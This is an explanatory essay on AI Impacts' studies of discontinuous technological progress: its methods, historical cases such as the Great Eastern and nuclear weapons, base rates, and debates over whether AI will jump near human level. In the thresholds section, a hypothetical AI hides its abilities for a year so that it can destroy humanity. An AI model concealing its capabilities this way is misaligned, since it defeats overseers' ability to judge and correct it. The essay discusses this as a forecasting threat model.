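# Katja Grace and AI Impacts on discontinuous progress and the human range

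## What did AI Impacts want to know, and how did it measure a jump?

Katja Grace, a researcher with a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology, co-founded AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the long-term effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It publishes this evidence as web pages that open with a conclusion and then give the support for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, provided early funding through a grant of $49,310, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*. The project has since shrunk, and AI Impacts lists eighteen past contributors and one current researcher, Grace. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Grace was still publishing on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025.

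One of the project's main questions is whether AI will improve gradually up to and past the human level or get there in a jump. The question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Grace told the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that she breaks such questions into smaller ones until somebody can answer them. To assess the claim that AI will jump, one can check whether other technologies jump, and then whether AI differs from them in some way that matters. The first check yields a base rate, a starting estimate taken from comparable cases. The project therefore studied past technologies, including the quality of cotton gins before 1793.

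The question is still open. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through AI that improves itself.

### Why AI might jump, and why it would matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known case for rapid progress in the book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the relation at the centre of it:

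rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance doubles the rate of progress.

If recalcitrance fell near human level, the same team would get more improvement out of each month's work. Bostrom suggests several ways this could happen. Researchers might find the last insight they needed when everything else was ready, an AI that had learned to read well might absorb the whole internet, or a project might buy many times more hardware. If recalcitrance rose instead, the easy gains would run out and each further step would take more effort, as already happens when societies try to raise human intelligence through better diet and public health. Progress would then slow around human level unless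 effort grew at least as quickly as the difficulty.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall or hold steady and effort to grow, at first because human-level AI would attract investment, and later because the AI would reach "crossover", the point at which its own work drives most of its further improvement. He thinks AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it in minutes to years, though he does not rule out decades. The guide's author doubted the argument, and a commenter on the guide explained one weakness. An AI that reaches human level gradually will probably have already read most of the internet and used a great deal of hardware, so these easy sources of improvement would no longer be untapped.

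The equation is compatible with either side, since a gradual fall in recalcitrance bends the curve upwards and an abrupt one produces a jump. Grace told Filan that she separates progress before crossover from progress after it. The history of other technologies bears mainly on the earlier period. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in an ever faster loop, would be strange enough that she would not dismiss it just because nothing similar happened with bridges or ships. But for such an explosion to start out of nowhere, AI's usefulness in AI research would first have to leap from poor to very good. That would be a jump of the ordinary kind, so the history of other technologies is relevant to whether to expect it.

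AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists three reasons it matters whether progress jumps. A jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. It would also make a single critical deployment, one release on which a great deal depends, more likely, along with other sudden surprises. AI Impacts holds that the first two arguably require a large jump, presumably because smooth progress leaves the runner-up with something nearly as good as the leader's and lets people learn from a slightly weaker system before the dangerous one arrives.

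The answer also affects what is worth studying. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), if AI is likely to jump, researchers should study how to prepare and how to get a warning. Predicting when present trends will reach human level becomes less useful, because AI would not get there by following those trends.

### Choosing what to measure

The project calls an advance a discontinuity if it puts some metric, such as the length of the longest bridge span, well ahead of its past trend. The trend is the record of the metric's best values over time.

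*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. The suggestions came from a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts, image searches for graphs with abrupt steps, and a 2015 bounty that paid between $50 and $500 for a strong example. Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that bounty entrants had to send a paragraph with sources, ideally including a series of measurements over time. AI Impacts never finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions, often for lack of data.

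The suggestions were usually things, such as Whitney's cotton gin, rather than trends, so the researchers had to pick metrics that each one might have affected. For the gin, these could include cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries. A machine can cause a jump in one of these metrics and barely change another. Many of the choices depended on what data was available. The team also left out metrics that were almost certain to contain jumps for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

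AI Impacts had no formal procedure for selecting cases and went looking for jumps, so its collection is heavily biased towards them. It therefore treats the frequency it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps in the rest.

Old records are patchy, so AI Impacts adopted rules for the gaps. If a source puts a record somewhere between 10 and 12, the team enters 10, the value it is sure of. If an advance came at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015, the team enters 2015. An entry that is too low makes the next advance look bigger, while a date that is too late makes the advance itself look smaller, because more years seem to have passed since the previous one.

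### Calculating the size of a jump

For each new record, the researchers first decide what the trend looked like up to then. They assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow something else. They treat data that do not bend upwards as linear, and lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. They then calculate the average rate of progress between the previous record and an earlier one, which need not be the first. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose, they might measure the rate only from 1967 when judging a record set in 1992. They do not score a record with fewer than two predecessors, because there is no trend to compare it with.

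For a linear trend the size of the discontinuity, in years, is

(new value − old value) / yearly rate − years elapsed

In the project's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

An exponential trend grows by a constant proportion, so the same calculation uses logarithms:

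(log of new value − log of old value) / yearly rise in the log − years elapsed

Suppose the metric in the example had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at 600. The jump to 800 would then equal about 81 years of progress, because exponential growth adds more units each year.

Measuring in years makes ships comparable with explosives, but it also gives a larger score when the old trend was slower. If the old rate were 0.2 units a year instead of 2, the same 200 units would make a discontinuity of 995 years. The formula breaks down at a rate of zero, so AI Impacts sets aside the first appearance of a thing. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world once went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but isn't interesting. Subtracting the elapsed years keeps a catch-up from counting as a discontinuity. If nothing happens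 for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the metric is back on its trend and the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. A new point will often miss the best-guess line when the earlier points are few or scattered, so a researcher also judged, case by case, whether the advance clearly broke from a well-established trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if it passed this second test.

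This last step is subjective. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that she made the judgements herself and required a bigger jump when the trend was ambiguous. She classed ten events as both large and robust. She had corrected enough errors in the data to assume that more remained, but she would have been surprised if further checking had added or removed more than three events.

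### The *Great Eastern*

The size of a jump depends heavily on which past trend it is measured against, and this matters most for Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*. When it launched in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship. There is no long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest class of warship. This is a reasonable substitute because the largest ship in the world was always at least as big as the largest of these warships, and three years before the launch it was only slightly bigger. The trend for all ships therefore cannot have been much steeper than the Navy's.

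The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the weight of the ship. The scores are so high because the warships had been growing so slowly. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, about six times the 3,759 tons of the Navy's record-holder of 1852. If that gain equals 416 years of growth, the trend was rising by less than half a percent a year.

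The warship data, however, fit a different curve better. Plotted as 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage, they fall roughly along a straight line that slopes down to zero in about 1869. In terms of tonnage, this line is a hyperbola, so growth keeps accelerating and ship size goes to infinity at that date. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead of this curve in tonnage, and Grace gives a range of 11 to 13 years across tonnage and displacement, using a similar curve for displacement. Against these curves, the Navy's eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in tonnage and six in displacement disappear.

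The *Great Eastern* was still exceptional, because 11 years was the highest score any ship could get. The hyperbola fitted to earlier ships reached infinity in 1869, 11 years away, so it predicted every possible size by then. Ships did not follow that curve, and about forty years passed before anyone built a longer one. The real difficulty is that the size of the surprise depended on the curve that best fitted the past, and an observer in 1857 could not have known how poorly it would predict the future. Grace kept the ship on her list of large, robust discontinuities but admitted that she was unsure what to make of the episode.

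The size of a jump also depends on the metric. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, looked at ship length. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and Sempere puts the discontinuity at about 40 years. This is consistent with a sixfold increase in volume, because a ship with six times the volume and the same proportions is only about 1.8 times as long.

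### A jump, a fast rate and an early date

People often conflate the claims that AI progress will jump, that AI will improve fast, and that it will reach human level soon. The numbers from the project's example can show how these claims differ. Suppose human level is 800 units and AI reaches it in five years.

A metric that stands at 600 today, on a trend of 2 units a year, might reach 800 in five years through a single breakthrough. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so this is a jump of 95 years. The metric might instead climb from 600 to 800 over the same five years at 40 units a year, as it has been doing for some time. Progress is then very fast, but there is no discontinuity, because the gain took exactly as long as the trend implied. Or the metric might stand at 790 today and reach 800 over the same five years at 2 units a year, with neither a jump nor fast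 progress. A jump of 95 years could also come a century from now.

A trend that speeds up falls between the first two cases. The first point on the steeper path may well count as a discontinuity against the old rate. After two such points in a row, AI Impacts generally accepts that progress has sped up and starts a new trend at the third. From then on, it measures progress against the faster rate.

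For someone hoping for time to react, the steady climb of 40 units a year may be nearly as bad as the breakthrough, since it makes as much progress in five years as the slower trend makes in a hundred. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* draws the same distinction. It argues that when thinking about AI safety shifted, people had lost confidence specifically in a jump, and it treats a fast but continuous takeoff as a separate possibility with its own practical consequences.

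## How often has technology jumped, and under what conditions?

When AI Impacts published its main results in April 2020, it had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity.

One event can make several metrics jump, so the 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity and five more produced a moderate, robust one. For the other 48, Grace thought the earlier trend too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. AI Impacts gives these sizes for the ten:

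| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
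| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

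These ten events account for all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities. The pyramid counts three times because AI Impacts tracked three measures of structure height that coincided at that date. The *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count twice each.

### Explosives, aeroplanes and superconductors

Over roughly a thousand years, the best chemical explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase is about eleven more doublings, which would have taken between five and six thousand years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and arrives at about seven thousand years. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than three thousand years.

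The bomb was much less impressive per dollar. An early bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and had the power of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so each ton's worth of energy cost about $16,800. Dividing the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, among the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises this to $111,000. A ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. The comparison is rough and somewhat biased against nuclear weapons, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no clear gain in cost-effectiveness.

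AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason. People search hardest for improvements on the metrics they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find. Buyers of explosives care about power per dollar more than power per kilogram. Power per kilogram jumped because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there was nothing in between to discover first.

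The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 for a different reason. Shipping companies had competed for decades for the Blue Riband, the title of the fastest passenger liner across the Atlantic, and the record rose slowly. Aeroplanes were gaining speed faster than ships, but this didn't affect the record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. Grace considered what would have happened if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to make the crossing in 1903. Its top speed of about 30 miles per hour matched the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber, planes had had sixteen years to get faster. AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, about four times the liner record.

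The intercontinental missile produced a jump in speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only by going fast. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the late 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone tracking rockets separately could have predicted this, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and would already be very high when rockets entered the comparison.

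Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one known, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). That was in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, a rise of about 31 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 kelvin a year. The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 took it to 93 kelvin in 1987, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The size of the jump follows from the usual formula:

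(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

In 1986, a material from a new family of ceramics surprised theorists by superconducting slightly above about 30 kelvin, the limit physicists had drawn from the leading theory. This record was 26 years ahead of the trend, but the trend had been uneven, and Grace did not count the jump as robust. Researchers then tried related materials, and the large jump followed within a year. The record went on to rise by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year.

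### Famous inventions without a clear jump

An invention can change the world without causing a discontinuity in the obvious metrics. AI Impacts looked for penicillin's effect on syphilis, one of its key early uses, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either cases or deaths in the United States. Deaths fell a lot around that time, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using the drug widely. A tentative reading of the medical literature suggests that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug in patients who took it. It was far less unpleasant, which made treatment more likely. Even this improvement may not have been a jump, because treatment was already improving fast. Not long before, mercury was still a usual remedy, and doctors had begun deliberately infecting patients with malaria to treat them.

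AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts Whitney's 1793 gin 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per person per day, though Grace did not judge this robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead, but early records are so poor that the team may have missed the improvements leading up to them. American cotton production was growing as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years afterward.

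A later AI Impacts post, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that when the team looked into a celebrated advance, it tended to find lesser-known progress just beforehand, which could shrink the supposed jump or remove it altogether. It also observes that the first version of a new device is usually terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Grace estimates that a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so although the cable was two thousand years ahead of trend for short messages, it may have been no advance for long ones.

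### Where the jumps occurred

The clearest pattern is that "product features" jumped much more often than metrics closer to the point of the activity, such as cotton ginned per person per day. AI Impacts used "product feature" for a quality of a usable thing that is good to have but is far from its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3.

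The history of Atlantic crossings fits the idea that heavy effort makes progress smoother. The speed of liners competing for the Blue Riband rose in small steps, and the larger jumps came when fewer people were chasing the record. Records for size also depend on what somebody is willing to pay for. *Observed patterns* attributes many of the records for ships and buildings to a person with the means and the desire to build something large, with no important change in technology. The Paris Gun, which could shell Paris from 75 miles away, may be another case. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

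The figure of 4.6 needs some caution, though, because many of these trends overlap. AI Impacts tracked four versions of structure height, with five to eight discontinuities in each, and two measures of warship size, with seventeen between them. Structure height and warship size therefore account for about half of the 88 discontinuities, and the warship discontinuities disappear if the trend is fitted with a hyperbola. Four of the ten large, robust events also came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

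Discontinuities also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, and some of the overlap comes from the method, which scores the first point on a steeper path against the old rate. If the relationship is real, more fast progress may follow a jump. For example, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. But the faster rate does not always last. After Djoser, the Egyptians raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

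### Four base rates from the same data

The study yields several answers to the question of how often technology jumps. All of the figures below are for large, robust discontinuities.

| Base rate | What it estimates | Same figure for trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per trend per year | The chance that a trend jumps in a given year | 0.2% |
| 1.4% of new data points | The chance that the next record is a jump | 4.9% |
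| 14% of all progress | The chance that a trend passes a given level during a jump | 38% |
| 32% of trends | The chance that a trend jumps at some time in the period studied | 100% |

The yearly rate of jumps is useful for questions with a deadline. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 2% over 20 years. The 0.1% figure is an average across trends, weighting each trend equally. Pooling every year of every trend gives only about 0.02% a year, because most of those years fall in ancient centuries with hardly any data.

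The share of progress is so much higher because jumps are rare but large. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge then added more than 500 metres at once. That single record added more than the whole previous century had, and the trend passed 800 metres, for example, in the middle of the jump. For anyone who cares about one particular level of performance, and has no idea whether a jump is more likely there than elsewhere, the 14% is the right starting point. The 32% is much less relevant because it includes jumps centuries away from that level.

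All four figures are loose upper bounds for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps.

Even so, the results changed Grace's mind. AI Impacts had earlier written that discontinuities of more than about ten years "seem to be rare", but in 2020 she wrote that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but better suggestions arrived later, and the team came across many jumps where it was not looking for them. The change is less dramatic than it sounds because, as she also noted, the more systematic method picked up many departures that nobody would notice by eye.

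### A check on fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia article. He found that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

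To compare this with AI Impacts' 32%, Sempere assumed that about a third of his big discontinuities would pass the stricter test of being large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to 10%. The technologies that did jump took an average of 88 years to do so, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, so he put the yearly chance for such a technology at about 1%. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year for technologies in general, the same as AI Impacts' figure. Because the one-third is a guess and the two projects selected their cases very differently, the agreement is only limited evidence for that figure.

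An AI Impacts researcher replied that the assumption of one-third might be too high, since the 32% came from candidates that had already passed some screening. The two studies shared eight cases, and AI Impacts had found a discontinuity in three of them, all large and robust. The researcher also pointed out that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contained so many technologies that one of them was likely to jump at some point. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, although medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad ones. He conceded that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps, and suggested pooling several people's judgements.

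### Objections to the historical evidence

Much of the data is poor. For Atlantic crossings between Columbus and 1841, AI Impacts had only a database of slave voyages, and the three record trips in it were such outliers that the team did not look for jumps in that period. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years because it was much faster than his first. AI Impacts attributes the difference to chance, experience and the fact that on the second voyage he was trying to reach the place where he landed. The robustness test kept this episode off the list of ten. Errors of this kind could easily change the total of 88, but only an implausibly large one would eliminate the jump from nuclear weapons.

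The robustness test, which rests on Grace's judgement, cuts the number of large discontinuities from 39 to 14. Sempere thinks it cuts too many, because it discards jumps that probably happened but left no good records. His example is the fall in book prices after printing arrived. AI Impacts left that one out because prices had apparently fallen about as steeply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Printing had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

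The choice of curve also matters for records other than the *Great Eastern*'s. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the time needed to travel round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead of the trend in the time itself and 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm, so whether it passes the ten-year threshold depends on which is used. The switch to liners and trains around 1870 was 740 or 1,986 years ahead, which is large either way. Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, recalls that the team disagreed about what it was trying to learn by measuring discontinuities.

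A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless, because anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people it affected. Progress in large ships may have been gradual for European shipbuilders, but it was abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had still counted 12 big jumps, and that the true number would be higher if he had wrongly smoothed any others away. This is a fair defence of the count but a weaker answer to the point about who experiences the change, since a trend that specialists can follow may still surprise everyone else.

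A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* made a related complaint, that one can reach any conclusion by picking the technology, the period and the metric. On this view, a physicist could have learned far more about the coming bomb from the masses of uranium and its fission products than from the history of explosives. The author agreed that nuclear weapons broke the usual pattern and thought this exception should make people more worried about AGI. Grace also described her trends as a very non-uniform collection, and they cover things as different as pyramids and superconductors. A base rate from such a mixture is a reasonable starting point when one knows nothing specific about a technology, but evidence about how that technology works should quickly outweigh it.

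The discussion forum LessWrong included Grace's post in its review of the best writing of 2020, and *2020 Review Article* cites the project as an example of how historical examples can help ground people's models. One reviewer had remembered the finding as "jumps hardly ever happen", and was surprised on rereading by how many there were. This reviewer also suspected that studying past trends had already taught most of what it could about AI. Another reader, who specialised in the subject, replied that barely anyone had looked at it.

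A last objection is that some of these jumps came from sudden increases in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. One commenter on Sempere's post wanted to treat such cases separately, because a forecaster can model investment and judge whether a sudden rise is likely. Another pointed out that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities came from sudden investment, and thought that one AI forecast had mostly assumed, without argument, that no such surge would come. Modelling investment would have been little help with the bomb. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains that the United States tried to build nuclear weapons almost as soon as it realised they were feasible, and that only a few years before they were used, most physicists had not thought them possible.

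## Is there reason to expect AI to jump near human level?

In February 2018, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which examined whether AI differs from technologies like bridges and explosives in a way that makes a jump more likely. AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that progress is unusually likely to jump around the arrival of AGI, and found none that convincingly raised the chance of a large jump above the rate for technology in general. It acknowledged that many people who had thought about the topic disagreed, and it called the question open.

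This verdict is relative to the base rate, which AI Impacts called "extremely low" in 2018, when it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Its 2020 survey found far more, so anyone who accepts its view of the eleven arguments today should think a jump somewhat more likely than a reader in 2018 would have.

### Evolution and brain size

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor just seven million or so years ago, yet only humans build spacecraft. If a small biological change made such a difference, a small improvement in AI near human level might too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long predicted a sudden takeoff, relies heavily on this argument. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys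 and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The earlier increase made little difference to the world, while the later one led to mathematics, guns and nuclear bombs.

AI Impacts answers that natural selection favoured short-term physical and social success, not the things humans turned out to be good at. By that standard, early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. Engineers who aimed directly at human-like abilities would probably build somewhat worse versions of them first. Much of humans' success may also come from language, which lets a group accumulate discoveries, rather than from individual intelligence.

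Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the main defender of gradual progress in this debate, makes a similar argument. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because it had neglected an obvious improvement for years. AI companies care a great deal about how useful their products are, so they should overlook fewer such improvements.

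Yudkowsky grants that a deliberate search for general ability should produce a different curve, but he still thinks the human case shows something about what is possible. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants, and evolution did not have to add each skill separately. AI developers might come across a design that generalises as widely. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a jump is impossible, but it gives little idea of how likely developers are to reach such a design in one step.

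AI Impacts combines this argument with a related one about brain size. If small differences in brain size cause large differences in ability, adding hardware to an AI might improve it disproportionately. But developers would then have a strong incentive to use enormous amounts of hardware well before AGI. AI Impacts would find the two arguments more compelling if individual humans proved radically better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for, or if research showed how brain size affects particular skills.

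### A simple or sudden invention

Intelligence might depend on one fairly simple idea. Researchers could then find it in a step or two, and each step would bring huge progress because the idea is so valuable. AI Impacts mentions some reasons to suspect this, such as how quickly intelligence evolved. But this would cause a jump only if researchers don't already have the idea. If they do, perhaps in deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, then most of the remaining work is to add hardware and make adjustments, which would more naturally lead to gradual progress.

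AI Impacts objects that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Yudkowsky's examples are meant to supply some of this. The Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging a plane that had failed to fly, and the atomic bomb was not a bigger chemical bomb. The bomb is the better example because there was no energy source between chemical and nuclear for anyone to discover first. Whether intelligence has a gap like that depends on how minds work, and a survey of other technologies can only show that such gaps are uncommon.

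Another argument is that AGI may "start high". It would be the first of its kind, so some measures might go straight from zero to an impressive level, much as the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts doubts that any such measure would matter unless a broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, also jumped.

AI Impacts had also heard that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered several board games with the same method, was a discontinuity, but it had not investigated the claim. If recent AI progress contained at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had been trying to improve, AI Impacts would expect more jumps around AGI. It would raise its estimate by more than the change in the base rate alone would justify, because the jump would also suggest that the many people who expected a jump had been right for reasons they could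 not fully explain.

### Copying and feedback

The best-known reason to expect sudden progress is the intelligence explosion. Human brains have driven technology so far without improving much themselves, but AI could improve AI. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if growth sped up enough in a short enough time, the people living through it would hardly notice the difference between it and a discontinuity.

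AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world. It wanted either a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth from relationships researchers can measure today.

Christiano adds that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that a small change in a feedback loop can have a very large effect. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows about 22,000-fold over ten thousand generations if each produces 1.001. A mediocre self-improver might therefore precede a great one by only days. But human researchers keep improving AI even when its own contribution is too small to be self-sustaining, so AI could pass such a threshold much less abruptly than a reactor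 does.

The researcher Tom Davidson has since built a quantitative model of the loop. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, early AI systems speed up research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human systems do the vast majority of the work. Progress accelerates without any one decisive insight, and the last stages go much faster than the early ones. People often call this a slow takeoff, though it may be very fast.

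The two remaining arguments in this group are about copying. Once developers have one AGI, they can cheaply run a huge number of copies, especially if finding and training it took far more computing power than running it does. AI Impacts thinks this rests on a confusion. People can also copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player. Cheap copying would magnify a jump with another cause, but it's hard to see how it would create one.

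### Thresholds

AI's economic value or its ability to take over the world might jump even if its technical skills improve smoothly, just as a boat that gets slightly better every year will one year be able to reach the next island.

AI Impacts thinks competition for the gains should smooth out most leaps in value. Suppose the best guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. The speed record might jump, but the gun would also cost far more, so buyers would see no great leap in value for money. AI Impacts was unsure how well the evidence supports this theory, but it fits the atomic bomb, which improved energy per kilogram enormously and energy per dollar hardly at all.

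The gun example works because manufacturers know about the threshold and want to cross it. Yudkowsky worries about a threshold that AI developers would not be aiming for. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity but needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon, and its IQ doubles every six months. Its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year. Progress would look slow from outside until the disaster, and competition between firms would not make the change more gradual.

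Human-level skill might also be a threshold, since an AI slightly worse than people at a job may be worth little, while a slightly better one could replace them. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and that AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow on some ability that matters for almost every task.

The last argument is that an AI able to replace a person entirely must be good enough at every part of the job, so it will probably be far better than a person at some parts. Self-driving cars safe enough for any road might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could jump when they spread. AI Impacts notes that people usually combine their own abilities with a new technology before it replaces them. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so navigation will not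 suddenly improve when the car takes over the steering. AI Impacts concedes that people cannot borrow some skills this way, but adds that large jumps are uncommon even though such replacements happen often.

Current AI is uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, cites Ethan Mollick's description of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz finds it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

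### What a trend can predict

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether smooth trends in the past are good evidence. Christiano argues that if someone can build a remarkable machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still remarkable one last year. He made this argument in *Takeoff Speeds*, which appeared on the same day as Grace's post *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018). He predicted that world output, which currently takes about 25 years to double, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

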